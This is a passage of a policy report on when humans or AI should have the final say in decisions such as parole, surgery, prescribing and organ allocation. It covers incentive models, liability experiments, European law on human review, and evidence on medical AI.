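A human who has the final say can always use what he or she finds, and puts in less effort only because the AI's option would also have been worth something. If the human doesn't have the final say, his or her work matters only when the AI finds nothing. The next table uses *b* = 1, α = 0.9 and β = 0.5.

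| AI capability (*E*) | Who has the final say | Human effort (*e*) | Fund's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Human | 0.75 | 0.800*B* |
| 0.5 | AI | 0.50 | 0.725*B* |
| 0.9 | Human | 0.55 | 0.900*B* |
| 0.9 | AI | 0.10 | 0.909*B* |

The human should have the final say when the AI's capability is 0.5, but not when it is 0.9. The two arrangements are equally good at 0.875. Giving the human the final say is better only because the human then works harder. If the human worked just as hard without it, letting an AI with capability 0.5 decide would give the fund 0.8375*B*. A larger conflict of interest favours giving the AI the final say. With β still at 0.5, the AI should have it at any capability if the human's favourite option is worth less than two thirds as much to the fund as the best option.

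A middling AI can also be worse than none. In this example, a human working alone makes the full effort and the fund gets 0.90*B*, more than it gets from either arrangement when the AI's capability is 0.5. The simple cost function exaggerates the effect, because it implies that a human working alone finds an option every time. But Athey and colleagues reach a similar conclusion more generally. If effort falls steeply as the AI improves, an organisation may prefer a less reliable AI than it could have. It may even prefer one whose suggestions the human dislikes, so that the human works harder to avoid them. In a hospital, it would be hard to justify giving patients a worse adviser to keep surgeons alert.

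The model leaves out much of what makes rare decisions dangerous. In the basic version, the AI either finds the best option or finds nothing, so it is never confidently wrong. In an extension, it sometimes recommends a worse option, but nobody checks its advice before following it. The model also omits blame for bad choices and professional pride in good ones. For people who simply want the best result, and so value the fund's favourite as much as their own (β = 1), both conditions give *e* = 1 − *E*, and the final say makes no difference to effort. The model therefore fits an investment committee whose members have pet projects better than it fits a surgeon who wants only to choose correctly between operating and waiting, though Athey and colleagues did not test it on either.

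### Blame without control

Blame also gives people a reason to make an effort, but it often falls on someone who could have done little to prevent the failure. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the human in an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The human operator takes the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and the people who built it.

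One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Maintenance workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of cooling water, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve then jammed open and water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed "human error". The plant's managers had known about the clogging for weeks, and its designers had left out the instrument the operators needed, but both got less of the blame.

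Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse but argues that they had much less control than the public assumed. A surgeon could be blamed in the same way after approving an operation on the advice of an AI that misread a scan, even if the surgeon had no practical way to discover the mistake. Famous accidents show that blame can fall this way, but not how often. There is some broader evidence from medicine, where researchers at Johns Hopkins University noted that people consistently hold physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators (reported in Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*).

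The reasons people blame the human are less clear. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision* (2026) compared three descriptions of a legal decision that turned out badly. The descriptions differed simultaneously in what the AI did, how much authority the human had and how easily the human could intervene, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these factors.

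The final say can also determine who pays for errors. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a lawsuit in Alabama over a death that involved software for detecting heart abnormalities. The developer was not held liable, because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. Such a licence gives a developer a reason to insist on human authority whether or not that authority makes patients safer. A hospital may have the same reason if it can pass its liability to the surgeon. In the first veto example, human review raised errors from 2 to 2.96 per 100 cases. A hospital that had to pay for errors made without review, but not for those made with it, would still save money by requiring review.

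This may be changing. Martin Hilbert, who studies algorithms in society, told Bettelheim that US courts are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does.

### How liability turns advice into a command

In a study published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues tested how jurors might treat a doctor who disagrees with an AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that more than 1,300 members of the public judged two invented lawsuits against a radiologist. In one, the radiologist had missed a brain bleed, and in the other, an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died. The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about an AI that had read the same scan. These are the main results for the brain bleed.

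| What participants were told | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and how often its "clear" results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 73% |

In the chest case, a missed lung cancer, 79% sided with the patient's side when the AI had found the cancer.

The AI's disagreement hurt the radiologist more than its agreement helped. Based on the brain bleed figures, a radiologist who used AI would lose a larger share of lawsuits than one who didn't if the AI had flagged more than about a quarter of the bleeds the radiologist still missed. The radiologist might miss fewer bleeds and so face fewer lawsuits, but each remaining lawsuit would be harder to defend.

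If the AI raises a false alarm and the radiologist rightly dismisses it, the patient is unharmed and nobody sues. The doctors' overrides that reach a jury are therefore mostly those in which the AI turned out to be right. The jury can't learn from its own case how often the AI is wrong, so someone has to tell it.

An AI adviser's recommendation can give a surgeon a strong incentive to operate even when waiting is better for the patient. Suppose the AI recommends removing a tumour, but the surgeon has good reason to put the chance of spread at 10%. With the losses used earlier (4 for a missed cancer, 1 for a needless operation), leaving the tumour alone has an expected loss of 0.4 and operating has one of 0.9, so the patient is better off waiting. But if the surgeon waits and the tumour spreads, there is a record of the AI's warning. If the surgeon operates, nobody can ever show that the tumour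 would have been harmless. A surgeon who thinks only of lawsuits should therefore operate even if the chance of spread is 1%. The surgeon still has decision authority, but the legal risk makes the AI's advice hard to reject.

Bernstein warns of this kind of *defensive medicine*, in which doctors order scans and tests to protect themselves. The experiment does not show that this happens, because the researchers did not study doctors' behaviour. The participants also read only short descriptions and did not deliberate as a jury. Richard Anderson, who runs a large malpractice insurer, has seen almost no lawsuits involving AI, according to KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law, and what to do about it* (2026). Doctors may still change their behaviour because they fear lawsuits, even if few are filed.

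Anderson also warns that following an AI against the usual standard of care is legally risky, but experiments give less support to that worry. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) told participants about a cancer patient who was harmed after a doctor chose either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy. An AI had recommended one of the two doses. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same choice. The sample included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts instead of juries.

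| | Standard dose, with the AI | Standard dose, against the AI | Nonstandard dose, with the AI | Nonstandard dose, against the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,202 US adults | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| 248 German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| 1,358 German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

All three groups rated the same dose as more reasonable when the AI had recommended it, and the difference was statistically clear in four of the six comparisons. When the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, participants judged accepting and rejecting it about equally reasonable. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) had found much the same with 2,000 US adults. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that liability need not discourage doctors from using AI. But the result is a concern for hospitals that rely on doctors to catch AI errors,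 because following the AI is never clearly riskier than overriding it and is sometimes safer. Still, the pressure to follow the AI is limited, since every average in the table is above the midpoint of the scale.

Several remedies could weaken this pressure. In the brain-bleed case, participants who learned the AI's error rate were more lenient towards the radiologist. Having the radiologist read the scan twice may also help. Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that, in a later study by the same group, nearly 75% of participants thought a radiologist who had read the scan once had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53% for one who had read it twice.

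In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to protect physicians when AI products harm patients despite being used as intended. Developers would be responsible instead, along with hospitals that require doctors to use a particular product. This puts more of the cost on those who control the system, but it could make doctors even more likely to defer to the AI when they shouldn't, because it would protect a doctor who follows bad advice but not one who overrides good advice. A fairer rule would protect both if their decision was reasonable given what they knew at the time, and would require that jurors be told how often the AI raises false alarms.

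An employer can create the same pressure without a lawsuit. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-giving without reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada for an AI to draft rulings on appeals over unemployment benefits, which officials hoped would cut the work from three hours to five minutes. A human referee signs the draft or, if they disagree with it, must revise it. The department then investigates the discrepancy, which gives referees who want to avoid the extra trouble a reason to sign anyway.

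### Who answers for the decision

So far, the final say has mattered because it changes how well people decide. Some people think certain decisions belong with a human even if an AI would make fewer mistakes.

One argument for giving humans the final say is based on accountability. A prisoner who loses years of freedom should be able to make a particular person explain the decision, and that person should face consequences if they made it badly. As far as anyone knows, an AI can't be dismissed or punished in any way that matters to it. Since it is unfair to hold people accountable for decisions they did not control, a human must control the decision.

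The last step is the weak one, because a person can control a system without deciding each case. The head of a parole authority could choose the AI, set its threshold, publish its results and resign if they are bad. We already hold ministers responsible in this way for departments that handle thousands of cases. The condition about control also counts against many human-in-the-loop arrangements. Elish's objection applies to blaming a board member for the AI's mistake when that member had five minutes to check a 400-page file.

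The head of the authority can truthfully tell a wrongly held prisoner that the system is excellent on average and that this case was bad luck. Huq (2020), a law professor, largely accepts that answer in *A Right to a Human Decision*. Criminal trials also convict some innocent people, and Huq argues that the relevant question is whether the system was flawed, not whether it erred in one case. But a convicted person has at least had a jury that considered only his or her case, which the prisoner has not. The disagreement is over whether that attention is valuable in itself or only because it tends to prevent mistakes.

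### Reasons and a hearing

Another argument is that when a government takes away someone's freedom or income, it owes that person an explanation and a chance to present facts that could change the result. If only a human can listen and give reasons, the government owes the person a human decision.

Huq tests this on the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error was discovered only when one conscientious official looked into it. It seems obvious that everyone in Taylor's position should be able to reach such an official.

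Huq replies that a right to human review would also attract people the system had correctly refused, and that the reviewer can't easily tell them from those it had wrongly refused. Suppose an AI refuses to release 100 prisoners, 20 of whom are harmless. A reviewer grants 70% of appeals by harmless prisoners and 30% of appeals by dangerous ones. If all 100 appeal, the review frees 14 harmless prisoners and 24 dangerous ones. If all the harmless prisoners appeal but only 20 of the dangerous ones do, it frees 14 harmless prisoners and 6 dangerous ones. The value of the right therefore depends heavily on who uses it. Huq expects wealth and education to be better predictors of who appeals than having a good case.

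Huq also cites what happened after 2005, when the US Supreme Court gave judges more discretion by making the federal sentencing guidelines, a simple scoring scheme, advisory instead of binding. Differences between judges' sentences rose sharply, and in some places almost doubled. Some studies found that racial disparities grew as well. Huq doubts that real differences between offenders explain the greater variety, though the variety alone does not prove that sentences got worse. He also describes more direct evidence from studies of probation officers, whose overrides made predictions of reoffending less accurate.

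Huq points out that governments often act without giving reasons. The US Supreme Court, for example, usually gives none when it declines to hear a case. He adds that people choose an algorithm's purpose and data in advance, so its decisions have human reasons behind them. This is only partly convincing, because a prisoner who asks "why me?" learns little from being told why the designers chose 21 factors. Huq is more convincing when he questions whether a human decision is always more dignified, since an official who is rushed, hostile or contemptuous can humiliate a person in a way that an impersonal system does not.

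General AI models weaken the argument for a human hearing in one respect. Huq was writing mainly about systems that classify people from a fixed set of facts. A general model can read a prisoner's letter, ask about an unclear point and write an explanation that refers to the answer. It can supply much of what people want from a hearing, although its stated reasons may not be what produced the recommendation. Human officials' reasons have the same weakness. The Nevada plan shows that a human signature does not solve this, because the person signing may not have worked through the case.

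A hearing also does not require a human to have the final say. An official could listen to the prisoner, check the disputed facts, correct the file and run the AI again. In Taylor's case, that would have been enough. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) argues for an individual right to challenge AI decisions in addition to oversight of the whole system. Limiting challenges to new, verifiable facts would reduce Huq's problem of undeserving appeals. But it would not help a prisoner who agrees with every fact in the file and thinks the conclusion is unjust.

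Huq concludes that none of the usual arguments justifies a general right to a human decision, and proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* agrees and suggests that the public may one day demand AI decisions from government. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object that such comparisons between human and machine decisions overlook the emotional and moral side of deciding about people.

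Huq limits the plausible use of machine decisions to questions that arise often enough to supply good data, which excludes many that courts now settle at trial. Parole decisions are common enough, but a choice that a hospital faces 40 times a year may not be. The hospital would also find it hard to apply his standard of calibration, since checking it would take years of cases.

He also distinguishes forecasts from findings about the past. If 90% of the prisoners in one wing took part in a riot, that figure would be the same whether or not a particular prisoner joined in. Punishing everyone in the wing would be right nine times out of ten, but it would give no individual a reason to stay out of the next riot. A witness's testimony is different, because it would probably have changed if the prisoner had stayed in the cell. Such statistics are therefore a better basis for predicting what a prisoner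 will do than for punishing what the prisoner supposedly did. But an AI can also weigh testimony, so this distinction does not mean that a human must make the decision.

### Who chooses the values

Another argument for leaving the final say with humans is that data can't determine how many times worse it is to release a dangerous prisoner than to hold a harmless one. That judgment belongs to the people who bear the consequences or to their representatives, and an AI with the final say would be making it for them.

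The usual reply is that people can set the ratio in advance and let the AI apply it, as the threshold method allows. This works well if people know their values before the case arises, but a patient may not. Someone who has always said that survival matters most may feel differently when an operation would cost them their voice. Similarly, a legislature that sets one ratio for all prisoners can't foresee every case that calls for mercy. Huq answers that mercy is discretionary, so nobody has a right to it. That defeats a prisoner's claim to mercy, but a society may still want someone to have the power to grant it.

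The argument also supports giving the final say to some humans much more than to others. A patient may refuse surgery even if every expert and every AI thinks this is a mistake, because it is the patient's body. The surgeon has no similar claim to overrule an AI that the patient trusts. Only better results can justify letting the surgeon keep the final say over which options to offer. An investment committee is in the same position as the surgeon, because the money belongs to the pensioners.

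People who want a human to decide regardless of accuracy should be willing to say how many extra errors they would accept. Suppose an AI would wrongly refuse release to 10% of harmless prisoners and a human board to 15%. For every 1,000 harmless prisoners, the board would keep 50 more in prison than the AI would. Some prisoners might accept the extra risk in exchange for a hearing before a person, but it would be odd to impose it on the others in the name of their own dignity.

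### Human review in European law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

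The word "solely" might let an organisation escape the rule by having someone sign each decision. Official guidance requires meaningful review by a person who considers other factors. Huq notes that the regulation does not define how thorough that review must be. The reviewer might have to reconsider the whole case, or only check that the system followed its procedure.

The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA scores people on how likely they are to repay, and a bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In this report's terms, enough influence can count as decision authority. The Pennsylvania parole board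 followed the interviewer's advice in 742 of 743 cases. If the interviewer had been an AI and the same rule applied, its advice would seem to count as an automated decision.

The ruling makes it harder to pass off an automated decision as a human one by having someone sign it, but a high rate of agreement with the AI is ambiguous evidence of rubber-stamping. If an AI is right 98% of the time, a skilled reviewer should follow it in nearly every case. If a bank told its staff to reject more recommendations to prove its independence, its decisions would probably get worse.

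Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The high-risk category includes systems that assess the risk of reoffending and many AI medical devices, but not systems that advise on buying companies.

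The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for uses such as assessing offenders, and August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy, examined 41 policies of this kind in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He found that they rely on people to catch an algorithm's errors, although the evidence suggests that people mostly can't. He argues that the promise of human oversight also makes it easier for a government to adopt a faulty system and to blame the overseer when it fails. Tech Policy Press' *Human-in-the-loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* similarly argues that Article 22 misunderstands how human judgment and automated systems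 work together.

Defenders of the AI Act can answer that it does not assume any human can oversee an AI well, since Article 14 names automation bias and the separate article on users requires training and authority. This is only a partial answer, because knowing about a bias does not remove it, and a developer can provide every tool the Act lists without showing that overseers catch more errors than they create. A better defence is that, besides judging single recommendations, overseers can stop a system that has plainly failed and supply facts that it lacks. Neither requires them to be more accurate than the AI in an ordinary case. The evidence that oversight fails also comes largely from people who were worse than the AI at the task or who never saw results, and human review did improve accuracy when the human was the better judge.

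Green would require a government agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its proposed oversight works, before the public reviews the plan. He does not conclude that AI should decide alone. His requirement puts the burden of proof on the agency that wants the system, and would have exposed the weakness of a five-minute review in Nevada. A parole authority with 90 decisions a month could meet the requirement by running a trial in which its members see the AI's advice in a random half of cases.

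For a hospital with 40 cases a year, Green's test has the same drawback as a strict legal limit on failure rates. It could keep AI advice out for decades, while the surgeons went on deciding alone without having to prove anything. The test would be fairer if the hospital could use pooled results and also had to justify the surgeons' unaided decisions.

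## Medical decisions

Whether human review is worthwhile depends on how good the AI's advice is, and AI advice in medicine has improved quickly. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its diagnostic AI system, MAI-DxO. The system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases, compared with 36% for physicians. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. The system was much more accurate than these physicians, but it was still wrong in one emergency case in five.

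### How Microsoft tested its system

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the system and the test. One language model plays a panel of five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, the second picks tests, and the third argues against the leading theory. The fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and the fifth checks the panel's work for consistency.

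The test uses 304 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The human or AI being tested reads two or three sentences about a patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file reveals findings only on request. If asked for a test that the file doesn't mention, it invents a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant. Physicians checked 508 of its replies and flagged eight as possible problems, but none gave away the diagnosis. A separate model scores the final diagnosis from 1 to 5. A 4 counts as correct because the patient's care would be largely the same as with a perfect answer.

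Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Microsoft compared the system with individual physicians, not teams of specialists, but a generalist would normally call a specialist for a case this hard. The system's 47-point lead therefore probably overstates what a large hospital would gain on its hardest cases. The emergency comparison is more informative because emergency physicians often have to act before a specialist arrives.

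Simulated cases also leave out much of medicine. The simulated patients don't panic or hide a drinking habit, and their biopsies have a price but no risk of bleeding. Physicians can't see the patient, so they miss signs they would otherwise notice. Every patient in the journal cases has a notable disease, so these cases can't show how often the system would pursue an illness in someone healthy. The study involved no treatment, so it provides no evidence on whether patients would live longer. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will talk to the system and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones.

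### Evidence from real patients

Researchers at Harvard and the same Boston hospital tested OpenAI's o1 model on records of real emergency patients. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports that they graded its diagnoses at three points from the patient's arrival to admission, and that it matched and often outperformed doctors. Until trials have followed new patients, epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), a summary for clinicians, suggests using such models for second opinions, especially early on, when little is known.

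Arya Rao and colleagues found that large language models were highly accurate on the final diagnosis but weaker on the *differential diagnosis*, the list of diseases that could explain the symptoms (HealthDay, *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis*, 2026). Doctors may never test for a disease that is missing from that list.

Reporting on ultrasound scans of the heart is a routine part of cardiologists' work. In the AI ECHO INSIGHT trial, cardiologists finalised draft reports written by either an AI or a human. They could not tell which drafts came from the AI, according to Buzby (2026) in *AI-interpreted echocardiograms comparable to human reports, may halve reading time*. The AI drafts were *noninferior*, meaning that they were not worse than the human drafts by more than a margin the researchers had set. Cardiologists substantially changed 50.6% of AI drafts and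 49.7% of human ones, as O'Sullivan (2026) reports in *AI may help cardiologists review echocardiogram reports faster*.

These figures show how often cardiologists disagreed with a draft they had just read, which is a poor measure of accuracy. If reviewers overlook the same mistakes in both kinds of draft, the change rates will match no matter how many mistakes remain. Rigved Tadwalkar, a cardiologist who did not take part, said in O'Sullivan's article that the AI did about as well as sonographers (the technicians who usually write the first draft) but worse than cardiologists. It was better at judging the heart's pumping function and worse at judging aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. An error that makes stenosis look milder than it is may lead to a patient getting a new valve too late, but it counts the same in the total as a harmless error.

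The time saved also depends on the comparison. Cardiologists took about 8.5 minutes to write a report from scratch and 4.6 minutes to finalise an AI draft. But finalising an AI draft was only eight seconds faster than finalising a sonographer's (274 seconds compared with 282). The trial took place at a single centre and did not measure patient outcomes, so it supports using AI to write drafts but provides little evidence on whether AI should sign them.

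### Diagnosis and the choice of treatment

A biopsy, a genetic test or the later course of the disease can often show whether a diagnosis was right. So when a doctor and an AI disagree, a hospital can often settle the matter with another test instead of deciding whom to trust.

Agreement between a doctor and an AI is stronger evidence for a diagnosis than for the answer to a yes-or-no question, because two wrong diagnoses can differ. Suppose the doctor is right 47% of the time and the AI 80%, their errors are independent, and when both are wrong they name the same disease one time in five. They will agree in about 40% of cases and be right in about 95% of those. Real errors overlap more than this example assumes, since a misleading scan can mislead both, but the hospital can still use disagreements to identify the patients who most need another test.

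No test can settle a choice of treatment in the same way. Hamdy, Donovan and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 1,643 British men with early prostate cancer to monitoring, surgery or radiotherapy, and followed them for a median of 15 years. About 3% died of the cancer, with no significant difference between the groups. Surgery roughly halved the risk that the cancer would spread, but it left more men incontinent. Two men with the same diagnosis and probabilities could reasonably choose differently, and a more accurate AI could not show that either was wrong.

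Parsons and Rodman argued in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2026 that clinicians remain responsible for weighing a patient's circumstances and for the outcome. For example, a man who is the only carer for a wife with dementia may prefer a slightly riskier treatment that needs no long hospital stay, and he may mention her only because a doctor asked how he would get home. If an operation goes badly, someone has to tell the family, treat the complications and live with having advised it.

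The strongest reply is that the circumstances are the patient's own, and doctors are not especially good at weighing them. *Stop the Silent Misdiagnosis* (Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn, 2012) reports that doctors believed 71% of breast cancer patients would rate keeping the breast as a top priority, but only 7% of patients did. An AI adviser with an hour to ask about a patient's home, work and fears could learn more than a surgeon with ten minutes. A head of surgery can also be responsible for a system without deciding each case, and fear of lawsuits can push the person responsible for an outcome towards the wrong treatment.

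The reply still leaves the clinician some say, because surgeons must be free to refuse to perform operations they think will do harm. But that is only a right not to act, and it does not entitle them to withhold the AI's estimate from the patient.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has begun to let AI systems make some treatment decisions alone. The state already allowed one company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions. On October 5, 2026, it began a pilot in which Nolla Health's AI issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit (Becker's Hospital Review, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, and physician oversight loosens in stages. The table shows the rule of three applied to each stage, and how long each stage would take for an operation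 done ten times a year.

| Stage | What the physician does | Error rate still plausible if the record is clean | At ten operations a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Approves every prescription | Up to 3% | 10 years |
| Up to the 500th patient | Reviews decisions afterwards | Up to 0.6% | Another 40 years |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the sample | One operation every five weeks to sample from |

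For acne, an error rate of 3% is tolerable at the end of the first stage. The wrong cream may irritate the skin or leave the spots as they were, and the patient can stop using it. Acne is also common, and an AI that saw 50 patients a week would reach its 500th in ten weeks.

The weekly samples can catch a system that starts to fail. If the AI's error rate jumped to 5% and a physician checked 20 prescriptions a week, the first week's sample would have a 64% chance of including at least one error, and the first two weeks' samples combined would have an 87% chance.

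Even here, the ladder's early stages mainly measure whether a physician agrees with the prescription, because acne creams often take two or three months to work. Physicians also miss AI errors. If the reviewer notices only half of them, the true error rate could be as high as about 6% after 100 patients with no detected errors, and about 1.2% after 500. Those rates are acceptable for a skin cream but not for a drug that can stop the heart.

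For the operation, the first stage alone would outlast several generations of AI models. Fifty hospitals could pool their cases and reach 500 in a year, but with the modest similarity within hospitals assumed earlier (*ρ* = 0.1), these would provide only as much information as about 263 independent cases. Even then, the second stage would make no sense, because reviewing a decision the next day can stop a patient from using a prescribed cream but can't reverse the removal of an organ. An AI adviser for rare surgery could instead make recommendations that nobody acts on, while hospitals compare them with the surgeons' own decisions and the results.

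### What the rules encourage

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software as a device, while the states largely determine who may prescribe. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software that advises clinicians from the device rules. One condition is that the clinician can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify. A developer can therefore face lighter regulation by leaving the final decision to a doctor, whether or not the doctor catches any errors.

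A developer that wants its AI to act alone has a longer route to authorisation. *Atman Health Receives ARPA-H Award to Build Agentic AI for Cardiovascular Care* (Hodson, 2026) describes the company's plan for a system that adjusts heart-failure drugs. The company will first run the system in "shadow mode" at one centre. After a year, it plans to apply for an exemption that allows trials of unapproved devices. It plans to seek authorisation within two years through De Novo, the FDA's pathway for new kinds of device.

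In Atman's design, a language model reads records and talks to patients, but a separate program with fixed rules makes the clinical decisions. The program contains more than 9,000 criteria, gives the same answer for the same inputs and records its reasons, so it is much easier to test than a general model. But developers can write so many rules only because researchers have studied heart-failure drugs in large trials. Nobody could write as many for a type of tumour that surgeons have removed only 30 times.

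### Five decisions compared

The table compares five medical decisions on the factors that affect who should decide. In the third column, rarity means how often the whole health system faces the decision.

| Decision | Harm from a mistake | Rarity | Feedback | Data | Whose values count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine renewal | Usually small and reversible | Very common | Weeks to months | Plentiful | The patient's, mostly settled already |
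| Rare-disease diagnosis | Years of wrong treatment | Each disease rare, the task common | Often a confirming test | Textbooks, few cases | Few in dispute |
| Irreversible surgery for a rare tumour | Death, disability or spread | Very rare | Years, and only for the chosen option | Very few cases | The patient's |
| Organ allocation | Another patient's death | Thousands a year | Good, though incomplete | Large registries | The public's |
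| Withdrawal of life support | Death, or prolonged unwanted treatment | Common in intensive care | Hidden by the decision itself | Many cases, few reliable outcomes | The patient's, but unknown |

### Routine renewal

An AI should be able to renew most long-term prescriptions alone. The patient and a doctor have already chosen the drug, so the AI only has to check for changes, such as a new symptom, another medicine or a worrying blood test result. It can do this at every renewal, and its mistakes show up soon enough for someone to correct them.

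The alternative to an AI adviser is often no care at all. Hodson's article cites a 2024 analysis that found no practising cardiologist in 1,454 of the 3,143 US counties. The article also reports that only about 1% of eligible heart-failure patients in major registries were on target doses of at least three of the four main drug classes. Comparing an AI with an attentive cardiologist would therefore understate its value to many patients.

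Changing a dose is riskier than renewing a prescription. Rahul Deo, Atman's chief medical officer, warns that a single wrong adjustment in heart failure can send a patient to the emergency department with kidney injury or an irregular heartbeat. The AI should refer any renewal to a clinician if a recent test is missing or abnormal, and it should have to qualify separately to adjust doses, one class of drug at a time.

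### Rare-disease diagnosis

The AI and the doctor should each be able to add a disease to the list of possible diagnoses, and neither should be able to remove the other's suggestion without a reason. Missing the right disease can delay the diagnosis by years, while checking for a wrong one often takes only a blood sample. Suppose the doctor independently thinks of the right disease in 30% of cases and the AI in 50%. The list will include it in 65% of cases if either can add it, but in only 15% if both must agree.

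Where a confirming test exists, its result should then settle the diagnosis. This makes the AI's weakness on the rarest diseases much less dangerous, since a wrong suggestion does not lead directly to treatment. The doctor is still needed when the test is risky, such as a brain biopsy, or when no test can confirm the disease. Those cases are more like choosing a treatment, and the patient should decide how much risk to accept for an answer.

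### Irreversible surgery for a rare tumour

A patient with a rare tumour should decide whether to have an operation, using separate estimates from the AI and the surgeon. Both have few cases to learn from, so the best evidence may come from a surgeon elsewhere who has seen more of these tumours.

Asking about the patient's priorities first can make a disagreement between the experts irrelevant, even when the surgeon puts the chance of spread at 15% and the AI puts it at 30%.

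| How much worse the patient considers a missed cancer than a needless operation | Operate if the chance of spread is above | Surgeon's estimate (15%) | AI's estimate (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times | 10% | Operate | Operate |
| 4 times | 20% | Wait | Operate |
| 1.5 times | 40% | Wait | Wait |

Only the patient in the second row needs to know whose estimate is better. For that patient, a second surgeon should make an estimate without seeing the other two estimates, and the operation should wait if a scan could settle the question before the tumour does much harm. An AI should not be able to order the operation or rule it out, because nobody can yet show that its advice on such a tumour is reliable. Even if the advice were reliable, the patient would still have the right to refuse the operation.

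### Organ allocation

A published formula should rank patients waiting for a liver, as one already does in many countries. Since 2002, the United States has ranked most adults on its waiting list by a score called MELD, which uses blood tests to estimate how likely a patient is to die within three months. Surgeons there perform more than 10,000 liver transplants a year, and registries record deaths on the waiting list and after surgery. When one hospital declines a liver, another often transplants it, so researchers can sometimes see what would have followed from accepting it.

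Those records can expose a formula's mistakes. MELD underestimated how ill many women were because it used creatinine, a waste product that is usually lower in women's blood. A revised version introduced in 2023 gives women extra points. A flaw like this harms many people before anyone corrects it, but it is easier to find in one formula than in the separate judgments of a hundred hospitals.

Doctors have a duty to their own patients, which makes them poorly placed to choose between those patients and strangers. In 2012, investigators in Germany found that doctors at several transplant centres had falsified data to move their patients up the waiting list. So even when a formula ranks the patients, someone outside the hospital has to check the data that goes into it.

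People have to choose the values built into a formula for ranking transplant patients. When the United States introduced a new score for allocating donor lungs in March 2023, it gave 25% of the weight to the risk of dying without a transplant, 25% to expected survival afterwards and 20% to being under 18. Better predictions could improve the first two parts, but data cannot determine whether being under 18 should count for 20% or 10%. A public body should set those weights. It should also test any AI that supplies the predictions, then keep that AI unchanged while it is in use. A general model that reads each patient's file anew should not do the ranking, because a better-written referral letter might move someone up the list. The surgeon and the patient should still be able to decline a particular organ.

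### Withdrawal of life support

The family and doctors of an unconscious patient on a ventilator have to judge how likely the patient is to recover and what the patient would want. An AI can help with the first judgment, but its record is unusually hard to trust. If it predicts that a patient will not recover and doctors withdraw life support as a result, the patient's death counts as a correct prediction. Suppose the AI makes this prediction for 100 patients. Doctors withdraw life support from 90, who all die, and one of the other ten recovers. The AI is recorded as right 99 times. But if the 90 had the same chance of recovery as the ten, nine of them would have recovered on continued life support, and the AI was right only 90 times.

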